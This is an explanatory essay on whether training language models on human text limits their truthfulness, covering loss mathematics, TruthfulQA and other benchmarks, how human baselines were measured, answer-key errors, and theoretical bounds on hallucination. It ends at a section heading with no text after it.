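# Whether training on human text caps the truthfulness of language models at human levels

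## The claim that imitation limits truthfulness

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn by predicting how each passage continues in an enormous body of text written by people. That text includes people's mistakes. Researchers disagree over whether a model that learns this way must repeat those mistakes or can become more truthful than the people it learned from.

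*Dispelling the Myth* (Macdonald, Germine and colleagues, 2017) reports an online survey of 3,045 American adults, all with at least some college education, in which 76% wrongly marked as true the statement that seeing letters backwards is a common sign of dyslexia. Educators did somewhat better, but 59% still believed it, as did half of the 234 people who had taken many university courses on the brain.

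If people on a web forum answered this question in the same proportions as the 3,045 adults, the best guess for a program built only to predict the next word after the question would be "Yes". Guessing "No" would be correct about dyslexia but would mispredict the forum's answer three times out of four. The proportions in real training text are probably different, because people who write about dyslexia are not a random sample of survey takers, but the worry doesn't depend on the exact figure.

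### How a model learns from text

The guessing game is called next-token prediction, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each point in the training text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model's cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over the whole text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce this loss.

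For the forum we can work out what the loss rewards. Say a share *q* of the answers are "Yes" and the model gives "Yes" the probability *p*. The average loss on the answer is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)

and setting the derivative with respect to *p* to zero gives *p* = *q*. With *q* at 0.76, the model does best by putting 76% on the false answer, for a loss of about 0.55. A model that put only 5% on the false answer would have a loss of about 2.29, roughly four times as bad. Whether reversed letters really are a sign of dyslexia appears nowhere in the formula.

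Researchers call a model that has had only this training a base model. The assistants that most people use have been trained further. For instance, developers fine-tune them on examples of good answers, or have people rate their answers and train them to give the kind that rate highly.

A base model produces probabilities, and a program uses them to choose an answer. This choice is usually controlled by a setting called temperature, *T*. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the forum model answers "Yes" 76% of the time, just as the forum does. At 0.5 it answers "Yes" 91% of the time, and near 0, where the program always picks the most likely answer, it always answers "Yes". In the same survey, 36% of the adults believed that we use only 10% of our brains. For that question, the model gives the false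 answer 36% of the time at a temperature of 1, 24% at 0.5, and never near 0. A claim that a model "matches human error rates" therefore needs to specify the temperature, because lowering it makes the model repeat majority mistakes more often and minority mistakes less often.

### Truthfulness, accuracy and honesty

Most of this literature uses "truthfulness" to mean how rarely a model asserts something false. Accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. A model that replies "I don't know" to every question is perfectly truthful but has an accuracy of zero, so tests of truthfulness usually also score whether the answers contain any information.

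*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a truthful system as one whose statements are true, and an honest system as one that states only what it believes. A teacher who tells a parent that reversed letters are a sign of dyslexia, and believes it, is honest but not truthful. Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness as the standard for AI, mostly because one can check it by comparing a statement with the world, without first settling what it means for a program to believe anything. They also pointed out that a system whose only rule is to say what it believes has an incentive to come to believe any falsehood it would gain from asserting.

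Researchers can sometimes identify something like belief by examining a model's internal workings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a survey of open research problems, uses this to distinguish dishonesty from incompetence. A model that makes a false statement is dishonest if it assesses the statement as false, and incompetent if it assesses it as true. The document treats honesty as having no working definition when nobody can tell what the model assesses. A model that repeats the dyslexia myth could be either dishonest or incompetent, and we can't tell which from the wording of its answer.

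### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of truthfulness, gave the worry about imitation its standard form. A model can give a false answer because it learned its training text badly, or because it learned well from text that contains false claims. When asked for 1241 × 123, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered 14812 (the product is 152,643), an error that a larger model with more training should avoid. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, which is what a lot of people say. Lin and colleagues called the second kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high probability on the model's training text. If they were right about the cause, larger models should produce more of these falsehoods.

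The researchers wrote 817 short questions that they thought some people would get wrong, in 38 categories including health, law, conspiracies and fiction. They tested a first batch on the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and removed the questions it consistently answered correctly, leaving 437. They drew on that experience to write the other 380, but didn't test those on the model. The models answered at temperature zero, and the researchers marked the answers by hand, counting "No comment" as truthful.

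The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for one human participant with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person. Larger models tended to be less truthful. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family, for example, was 17% less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

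The 58% is a poor guide to how often GPT-3 was wrong in ordinary use, since more than half of the questions were included partly because it had failed to answer them reliably. Selecting questions this way could also have favored ones that GPT-3 got wrong because of odd phrasing rather than imitation. Lin and colleagues checked for this by changing one to three words in a question, which kept its form but turned it into plain trivia. Larger models did better than smaller ones on those versions. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference, and GPT-Neo/J got worse with size even though it hadn't been used to select the questions. Wording alone therefore doesn't explain the result, though Lin and colleagues granted that they could not rule out every subtler weakness.

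"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" suggests that fine-tuning models with an objective other than imitating web text is more promising than making them bigger. It predicts that very large models will repeat fewer falsehoods because they are better at inference, but will still repeat those where the false answer is much more common in the text than any true one.

In January 2025, the benchmark's creators reported in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that scores now seemed to rise with model size even for base models, and that the strongest model they tested was probably close to human level. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or outdated, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that test material has got into training data (contamination).

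### Two positions and three claims

The argument for a limit is that training pushes the model's probabilities towards the proportions in the text, so a model that matched them perfectly would give false answers as often as its sources do. More data and more parameters bring the model closer to those proportions without changing them. *The philosophical misconception behind the LLM cult*, a sceptical blog essay, makes a related point about knowledge. A large body of text contains claims that the Earth is round and claims that it is flat, and a model trained on both will give either answer depending on how the question cues it.

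*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), the best-known reply, argues that predicting text is a different and harder task than writing it. It responds to the argument that a model which only has to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a reader who has to predict the factors from the product must find them. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about mistakes. Someone who can predict your errors does not thereby make them, and could act them all out on stage without being as error-prone as you are. Several readers objected that this is a fact about the task, and that no actual model need come close to doing it perfectly.

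Owain Evans, who had co-authored TruthfulQA three years earlier, takes an intermediate position in *How do LLMs give truthful answers?* (2024). He suggests that a fine-tuned model answering without reasoning first combines many human answers and gives more weight to sources that tend to be right. He offers this account as partly speculative. If it is correct, such a model can do better than most individuals but will still do badly on subjects where nearly everyone's answers are poor.

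I think much of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. Yudkowsky's actress illustrates this well, because she says something mistaken even though she knows better.

One claim is that training on human text limits what a model can work out, so its picture of dyslexia, or of anything else, cannot be more accurate than the writers' own. Yudkowsky attacks this claim. It would be false in its general form if a model had clearly inferred from its training text even one truth that none of the writers knew.

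Another version of the claim is that imitation caps the truthfulness of the model's output. The loss calculation for the forum supports this directly, at least for a base model at a temperature of 1. The cap could hold even if the model had learned the truth, since the loss rewards the answer that people would have written. TruthfulQA measures output, and its results vary a lot with the prompt. GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions with the prompt that encouraged truthfulness, about 20% with a neutral prompt, and about 12% with one that encouraged falsehood. Lin and colleagues found that the prompts made no significant difference to the share of answers that were both true and informative, so most of the gain came from less committal answers and doesn't show that the model had already learned the correct ones.

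That result also shows that a limit on what the model can work out would not by itself limit its truthfulness. A model that knows very little can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer, if it can tell which questions it doesn't know the answer to.

The strongest claim is that a model first trained on human text has a cap on its truthfulness that no further training can lift. Lin and colleagues plainly did not believe this, since they recommended other training as the remedy. Nor did Evans and colleagues, who listed imitating web text among the techniques that may produce untruthful systems and then discussed alternatives, from imitating curated and annotated text to rewarding answers that human evaluators judge to be true. Some evidence supports them. According to *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, base models score well below chat models that do equally well on standard tests of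 knowledge and mathematics, and the obvious difference between the two groups is the later training.

Someone can consistently believe that a base model will repeat the dyslexia myth, that it can nevertheless work out the truth, and that further training will fix the problem, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to. One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* went further in 2024 and called the question of a model trained purely on prediction academic, because developers now add many other kinds of training. I only half agree, because later training starts from what the base model has learned. If that includes the truth about dyslexia, later training only has to bring it out. If it doesn't, the truth has to come from somewhere else, such as the people who rate the answers, and half or more of them may believe the myth themselves.

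## Which people a model is compared with

A model that repeated the dyslexia myth 55% of the time would do better than the adults in the 2017 survey as a whole and slightly better than the educators, but worse than the people who had taken many university courses on the brain. Whether the model has reached "human level" depends on which group it is compared with.

### Five people and ten questions

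Suppose that five people answer ten factual questions, with these results:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 7 |
| Ben | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 7 |
| Chloe | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Dev | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Eve | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 7 |
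| Majority | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9 |
| At least one | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 |

A model with eight right answers beats every person here and loses to their majority vote.

Now suppose that the last three questions are about reading, which Eve teaches, and that she gets all three right. If the model's two mistakes are on questions 9 and 10, it scores eight to Eve's seven on the whole test but only one to her three on reading. With an hour and a search engine, Eve would probably correct her mistakes on the other subjects too.

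So "human level" could mean any of these:

- the average person (seven in the example)
- the best individual (also seven here, though real groups are rarely so even)
- a specialist on questions from their own field (three out of three)
- a specialist with time and search tools (perhaps ten)
- the majority of a group (nine)
- everything that at least one person knows (ten)

Nobody in the group reaches the last of these levels. If you had only the five answer sheets, you would see four people agreeing on question 10 and have no reason to side with Eve. You would need a way to tell whom to believe. A language model is in a similar position because its training text contains something like everybody's answer sheets.

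The total also doesn't show which questions a model got right. A model that missed questions 1 and 2 would score eight, less than the majority, but it would be right on question 10, where four people out of five were wrong. That one answer is better evidence than the total of whether a model can be more truthful than its sources.

### How TruthfulQA measured people

The 94% that Lin and colleagues gave as human performance on TruthfulQA comes from one graduate student. The student read instructions explaining the benchmark, then answered 250 of its 817 questions, chosen at random. The student could search the web but spent less than two minutes on each question.

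With a sample of 250 questions, the student's score of 94% has a margin of error of roughly three percentage points either way. That margin applies only to this student, and one person's score can't show how much people differ from each other.

The marking is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers marked 6% of the student's answers as false, about 15 in all, but suspected that a third of those were disagreements with their own verdicts rather than mistakes. A second person picked the true answer from a pair on 100 questions and disagreed with the researchers on 7% of them. The researchers reworded 43 questions as a result, and estimated that people who had read the instructions would dispute their verdict on 2–6% of questions. A model that scored 96% would therefore not be clearly more truthful than the student.

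The figure shows that an educated person who knows what the test is about, and can look things up, avoids nearly all of these falsehoods. It is weak evidence about the average person, and even weaker evidence about people who write on web forums from memory. The comparison with GPT-3's 58% is also uneven, because GPT-3 had no search engine and Lin and colleagues had filtered the questions against GPT-3 but not against the student.

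### Experts, non-experts and checkers

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, has separate baselines for experts and non-experts. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting errors they identified afterwards. Highly skilled people from other fields got 34%, even though they spent more than half an hour per question on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would get 25%. On TruthfulQA, two minutes of searching was enough for a very good score, so "a person with web access" can be a high or low bar depending on the questions.

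Developers usually report scores on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. It contains questions that the experts answered correctly. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, no more than one of three non-experts answered each of them correctly. Selecting questions partly by the experts' correct answers inflates their score on Diamond relative to the wider set. The 65% figure therefore doesn't apply to Diamond, although Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page attaches it to those 198 questions. LabIndex, a website that compiles figures from elsewhere, gives 81.3% for experts on Diamond. That number is hard to reconcile with a rule that both experts had to answer every question correctly, so at least one of the descriptions is probably imprecise. An unbiased baseline would need experts who had no part in selecting the questions.

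SimpleQA's figure for human accuracy comes from a quality check. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) collected 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. One contractor wrote each question and its answer, with a link to a supporting web page, and a second answered it independently. The researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. A third contractor answered 1,000 of the questions, and an automatic grader marked 94.4% of those answers correct.

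Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 answers marked wrong. The grader had made a mistake on 15 of them, the contractor had given an incomplete answer or misread a source on 13, and the other 28 involved problems with the questions or the reference answers. If we leave out those 28 questions and correct the grader's mistakes, the contractor was right on 959 out of 972, or 98.7%. This is how well a careful person does with access to sources, on questions where two other people have already found the same answer. Without sources, most people would know almost none of the answers.

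*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should publish when they compare a model with people. Its advice is for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but would suit any factual test. A report should state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, and what time, tools and incentives they were given. It should also include a margin of error for the human score and disclose any difference between the people's test and the model's, for example if experts answered only the questions in their own field. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will produce an artificially low baseline, which makes the model look more capable than it is.

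*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found that the reports gave many details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of predicting the results of scientific experiments, comes closer to the standard. Its baseline came from a separate group of experts, 74.4% of them with doctorates, who were each matched to questions in their own area. Each expert answered the questions twice, the second time with background information, to match how the models were tested.

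### Current models against people

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, reports 96.0% on GPQA Diamond for its newest model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five others, with no human score for comparison. All six are well above both the 81.3% that LabIndex gives for experts and the 65% for the wider set. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) had already called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, meaning that scores are too close to the top to reveal much about new models.

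Specialists do worse than models on some laboratory questions as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting, while human experts scored 21.1%. On a similar test about human pathogens, Beam scored 61% and the median expert biologist scored less than 31%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the experts answered only questions chosen to fit their fields and the model answered all of them, but this selection should have helped the experts. Although it outscored the experts, Beam still failed on nearly half of the virology questions.

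Results on broader knowledge are more mixed. *GRACE* (2025) describes live competitions between models and experienced quiz players, who buzzed in as soon as they thought they knew the answer. In every category, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a slightly better ratio of right to wrong buzzes than the humans, while the older GPT-4 had a worse one. On calibration, or how well confidence matches correctness, the stronger players were substantially better than the best models, but some of the other players were not. Whether a given model was better than quiz players could thus depend on the player and on what the organizers measured.

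The choice of questions can reverse a result too. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) compared a small model (1.7 billion parameters) with study participants on 36 general-knowledge questions. The model did better overall, but the participants did better on 24 of the questions. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested 30 open-weight models with up to 70 billion parameters and found them strong on science and encyclopedic topics but weak on popular culture and recent events. In a pilot comparison, people's scores fell gradually as questions got harder. On their weak topics, the models did about equally badly on easy and hard questions.

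SimpleBench compares models with the average person, using questions that catch out a reader who isn't thinking carefully. Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that models had climbed close to the average human score over the previous year and a half. They were still short of that score even though they were beating doctoral-level experts on another exam.

Some of the models' lead may come from having seen the questions before. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, were contaminated even under a conservative rule. Rewording the questions cut the accuracy of six models by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points in both law and ethics. Drops of this size would erase a narrow lead over people, but they are much smaller than Beam's lead over the virologists.

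All of these baselines are for people working alone. A panel of virologists who could confer might score much higher than 21.1%, just as the majority did better than Ana or Eve.

### Why exam accuracy is not truthfulness

GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0% on Diamond, so it gets about eight of the 198 questions wrong. If it had answered "I don't know" to those eight, its accuracy would be the same, but it would have asserted nothing false. The score doesn't reflect that difference because a multiple-choice exam gives no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for a wrong answer.

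SimpleQA counts right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of its questions correctly, got 60.8% wrong and declined 1.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, got 36.1% wrong and declined 35.0%, so it was more truthful than GPT-4o despite being less accurate. Of the eight models tested, the older Claude 3 Sonnet got the fewest questions wrong, at 19.3%, but it answered only 5.7% correctly.

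One way to combine the two is a score that Wei and colleagues suggest, which gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*p* for a wrong answer. If a model's answer has a probability *c* of being right, answering is worth *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) on average, so it should answer only when

*c* > *p* / (1 + *p*)

An ordinary exam deducts nothing for a wrong answer (*p* = 0), so a guess can only help. With *p* at 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. GPT-4o's share of right answers was 9.3 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but its share of wrong answers was 24.7 points higher. GPT-4o therefore scores higher only if *p* is below 0.38, and Claude scores higher if a wrong answer does even half as much harm as a right answer does good.

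Exams also consist of selected and checked questions, each of which requires one answer. In ordinary use, a model may make dozens of claims in a reply, on subjects nobody has tested. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, are only 1.4 points apart on GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI reports that they scored 4.2% and 12.2% respectively on a separate internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better). Even this benchmark may not measure truthfulness about the world, since, judging by its description in the announcement, it seems to cover false claims a model makes about its own capabilities.

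### Who sets the answer key

Suppose an exam has 100 questions and its answer key is wrong on five of them. A model that gives the true answer to every question scores 95, while a model that repeats the key's five errors and gets the rest right scores 100. An exam like this can't show that a model is more truthful than the people who wrote the key.

Mistakes in answer keys are common. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of SimpleQA's answers are wrong, even though two people had agreed on each one. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found mislabeled questions in fifteen benchmarks. In one question, Jake brought six balloons to the park and bought three more there, and the official answer for how many he brought is 9. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes keys that treat depreciation as linear when it is exponential.

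Answer keys for harder subjects presumably contain more errors, since fewer people can check them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) is a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of expert knowledge. It cites a claim by the research organization FutureHouse that about 30% of the original's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong. For GPQA Diamond, LabIndex cites Epoch AI's estimate that about 8% of the questions may be invalid, which would be 16 of the 198. If that is right, GPT-6 Astra, with about eight misses, must have given the official answer to at least half of the invalid questions. Some of those questions may have been merely ambiguous. The model may also have guessed some answers, seen the key, or made the same mistakes as the question writers.

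One response is to check the answer key where models disagree with it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for statistics exams, reviewing every multiple-choice question on which at most one model matched the key. It confirmed two errors in the key to a high-school exam.

This doesn't mean that the models are usually right when they disagree with the key. *Physics* (2025), a set of university problems, reports a check of 122 problems that two models got wrong in the same way. The answers were derived independently, and a second verifier confirmed errors in only six. The two models came from the same family, so they may well have shared mistakes. Agreement among models is no more reliable when they do the marking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that five models unanimously gave full marks to 13 answers that a human marker had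 given zero. Some of the disagreements arose because the models accepted vague answers.

Somebody has to check the derivation or the source to settle a dispute, because neither the key nor the models' consensus can settle it alone. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts do this for models' apparent errors. They counted an error against the model only if the problem was sound, the key was correct and the model's answer was wrong. This works as long as the experts can follow the problem. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that companies using benchmark scores to show regulatory compliance should disclose the credentials of the people who wrote the hardest questions.

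Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* is an attempt to test models without relying on human answers. It consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. A model that solves one has found something that no person knew. Few factual questions can be checked this way. No program can check whether seeing letters backwards is a sign of dyslexia, so whoever writes the answer key has to rely on studies of people with dyslexia.

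## Why exact imitation cannot beat the best source

In the forum example, the model with the lowest loss gave the false answer exactly as often as the forum did. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for any number of sources. It studies chess programs trained on records of human games, so the sources are players and the answers are moves, but the same mathematics applies to people answering factual questions.

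### The average of the sources

Suppose there are *k* sources, and that source *i* gives answer *y* to question *x* with probability *fᵢ*(*y*|*x*). To make each training example, we draw a question at random, pick one of the sources with equal probability and write down its answer. The probability that the answer is *y* is then the average over the sources:

*m*(*y*|*x*) = [*f₁*(*y*|*x*) + … + *fₖ*(*y*|*x*)] / *k*

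This average is the mixture distribution. Each answer earns a reward *r*(*x*, *y*), for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A source's score is its average reward across all questions. Zhang and colleagues say a model "transcends" its sources if it scores higher than every one of them.

If a model gives answer *y* the probability *g*(*y*|*x*), its cross-entropy loss on question *x* is −Σ *m* ln *g*, where the sum runs over all the possible answers. We can split this into two parts:

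−Σ *m* ln *g* = −Σ *m* ln *m* + Σ *m* ln(*m*/*g*)

Training can't change −Σ *m* ln *m*, which depends only on the sources. The other part of the loss is never negative, and it is zero only when *g* equals *m* for every answer. The model with the lowest possible loss therefore reproduces the mixture distribution exactly. On the forum, the unavoidable part of the loss was 0.55, and differing from the forum added 1.74 to the loss of the model that put only 5% on the false answer.

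The rest of the proof is short. The model's expected reward on a question is Σ *m*(*y*|*x*) *r*(*x*, *y*), which is linear in the answer probabilities: if you average the probabilities, you average the rewards too. Writing *R* for a score,

*R*(model) = [*R*(*f₁*) + … + *R*(*fₖ*)] / *k* ≤ the highest *R*(*fᵢ*)

because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. This is Proposition 1 of *Transcendence*.

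For example, suppose three sources are right with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and each supplies 100 training answers. About 90 + 60 + 30 = 180 of the 300 answers will be right, so the model will be right 60% of the time, far less often than the best source. The proposition rules out only beating the best source, but its proof shows that the model's accuracy equals the average of the sources' accuracies, which matches the best source's only if all the sources are equally good. A model trained on the answers of Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eve would average seven out of ten and would give Eve's correct answer to question 10 one time in five.

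The same holds for truthfulness, because the result applies to any reward. Suppose the reward is 0 for a falsehood and 1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose also that the source that knows 60% of the answers declines to answer the rest, while the other two guess. The three sources then assert falsehoods 10%, 0% and 70% of the time, and the model does so 27% of the time. The model sometimes declines to answer, but only as often as its sources do on average.

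Zhang and colleagues let the learner choose any function, so even a learner that had worked out every right answer would reach the lowest loss by making the sources' mistakes as often as the sources do.

### Where real models differ

The proof assumes that the sources have equal weight, that they all answer the same questions, that the training data are unlimited, and that the program samples from the learned probabilities without altering them. None of these assumptions fully holds for real language models.

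Some people write far more than others, so their answers carry more weight. The model still can't be more accurate than the best source, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value either. It could beat that source only if the weights shifted from question to question towards whoever knows the answer, a case that Zhang and colleagues left for later work.

The sources also don't all answer every question. In the chess database of roughly one billion games, most positions after about move 15 probably appear in only one game. A model given a new position, or a question nobody has written about, has to extend what it learned from similar cases. Its answer may be better or worse than the sources' average, and the proof doesn't apply to these cases.

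Developers also often sample at a temperature below 1, which can make a model outperform all of its sources if their mistakes differ. Most assistants have had further training that rewards something other than matching text. *Transcendence* excludes such training by design.

The departures described so far either help the model or could either help or hurt it. Limited data, by contrast, can make a model less truthful than any of its sources.

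### Falsehoods from error-free text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers a training text that contains no errors. It focuses on what it calls arbitrary facts, such as that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. If you haven't seen this reported, you can't work out whether it is true. By contrast, anyone who understands numbers can check that 572 is less than 120,523.

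For arbitrary facts, they proved that a model's hallucination rate, meaning how often it generates plausible falsehoods, has a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small corrections

The monofact rate is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of documents (each document contains at most one fact). Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. It is zero if, for each probability the model assigns, the statements given that probability have an average frequency in real text equal to it.

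The bound comes from the monofact rate, which is the chance that the fact in a randomly chosen training document appears nowhere else in the text. This rate is a good estimate of the chance that the next document people write will contain a fact that isn't in the text yet, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model will produce unseen statements about as often as people do. But it can't tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false. For example, each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Nearly all of the model's new statements will therefore be false.

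The people who wrote the original text knew what Alexa Wilkins had for lunch. The model has learned how often people report their lunches and in what style, but it has no access to the lunches.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of the birthday statements in its training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. The exact theorem subtracts corrections from this minimum, and they shrink as the data grow. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million statements but only about 8% with one million.

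In this example every source is perfectly truthful, so the model is less truthful than the worst of them. This is compatible with Proposition 1. With unlimited data, every fact would appear many times, the monofact rate would fall to zero, and a perfect imitation of truthful sources would be truthful.

Adding more text may not help much in practice. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural collections, a constant fraction of items appears only once, however large the collection gets. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that in this framework more training text alone can't eliminate hallucination while a model still generates statements from outside its training text, whether or not the model is calibrated.

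Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory on actual models in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the monofact rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly in a straight line from about 0% to about 50%. That is a smaller rise than the monofact rate alone would suggest, but miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts it. Larger language models they fine-tuned on biographies also hallucinated more when the monofact rate was higher. The researchers knew every true fact in these artificial datasets, but nobody can count the facts in a real training text as precisely.

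Kalai and Vempala's framework also treats as a "fact" anything that the sources might write, as Das and Srivastava explain. If people write that reversed letters are a sign of dyslexia, that counts as a fact, and a model that repeats it isn't hallucinating. The bound therefore doesn't cover imitative falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real training text to push error rates higher.

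### Why generating is harder than judging

Birthdays are an extreme case because they have no pattern at all. Kalai and colleagues also proved a more general bound, which covers any kind of error. They compare writing true statements with an easier-sounding task: looking at a statement and judging whether it is valid. The test for this task consists half of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half of errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test. If there are *E* possible errors, the model accepts a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/*E*, and rejects it otherwise. Then

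error rate when generating ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where *V* is the number of valid statements and δ is a measure of miscalibration. *V*/*E* is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

The factor of two arises because the test is half errors and half valid statements. If the model accepts a share *a* of the errors and rejects a share *b* of the valid statements, its misclassification rate is (*a* + *b*)/2. If it is also calibrated, it generates errors at a rate of about *a* + *b* or more. Each error it accepts has a probability above 1/*E*, so together these make up more than *a* of what it generates. Calibration means that everything it rejects has a total probability of *b*, and nearly all of this goes to errors, because there are too few valid statements to take up much of it.

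A model that misjudges whether statements are true 10% of the time will make errors in at least about 20% of the statements it generates. For birthdays it has never seen, it can judge whether a date is correct no better than chance, and almost every date it generates will be wrong.

The bound also applies to models that are too weak for a task. Older language models predicted each word from the two words before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, even though no writer would make this mistake. In a newer example, the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted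 one. A better model can remove errors like these, but it can't recover a birthday that is missing from the text.

Both bounds assume that the model is calibrated, and there is good reason to expect this of base models. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling their probabilities down or up would reduce its loss, so training should correct the error. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This supports the assumption only indirectly, because Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns the calibration of whole generated statements, which is much harder to measure.

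### What would lower the rate

Kalai and Vempala don't think hallucination is inevitable, despite their paper's title. Their theorem gives no reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in the training text. They suggest letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even one built entirely from its own training text. They also expect further training to reduce hallucination but make models less calibrated.

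Miao and Kearns deliberately gave up some calibration by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which made the models overconfident about those examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

Kalai and colleagues mainly hope to reduce hallucination by having models decline to answer. A program that had a list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very poorly. They argue that assistants keep guessing after further training because the tests developers care about reward guesses. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They want tests to penalize wrong answers, as Wei and colleagues suggested, and to state in each question how confident the model must be to answer.

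OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models that were about equally accurate on SimpleQA. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and only 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 52%.

A confidence threshold works less well against myths, because a base model's confidence in an answer reflects how often people give that answer. A 90% threshold would stop the forum model from answering the question about dyslexia, but with a 75% threshold the model would still repeat the myth.

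## How independent errors cancel in training

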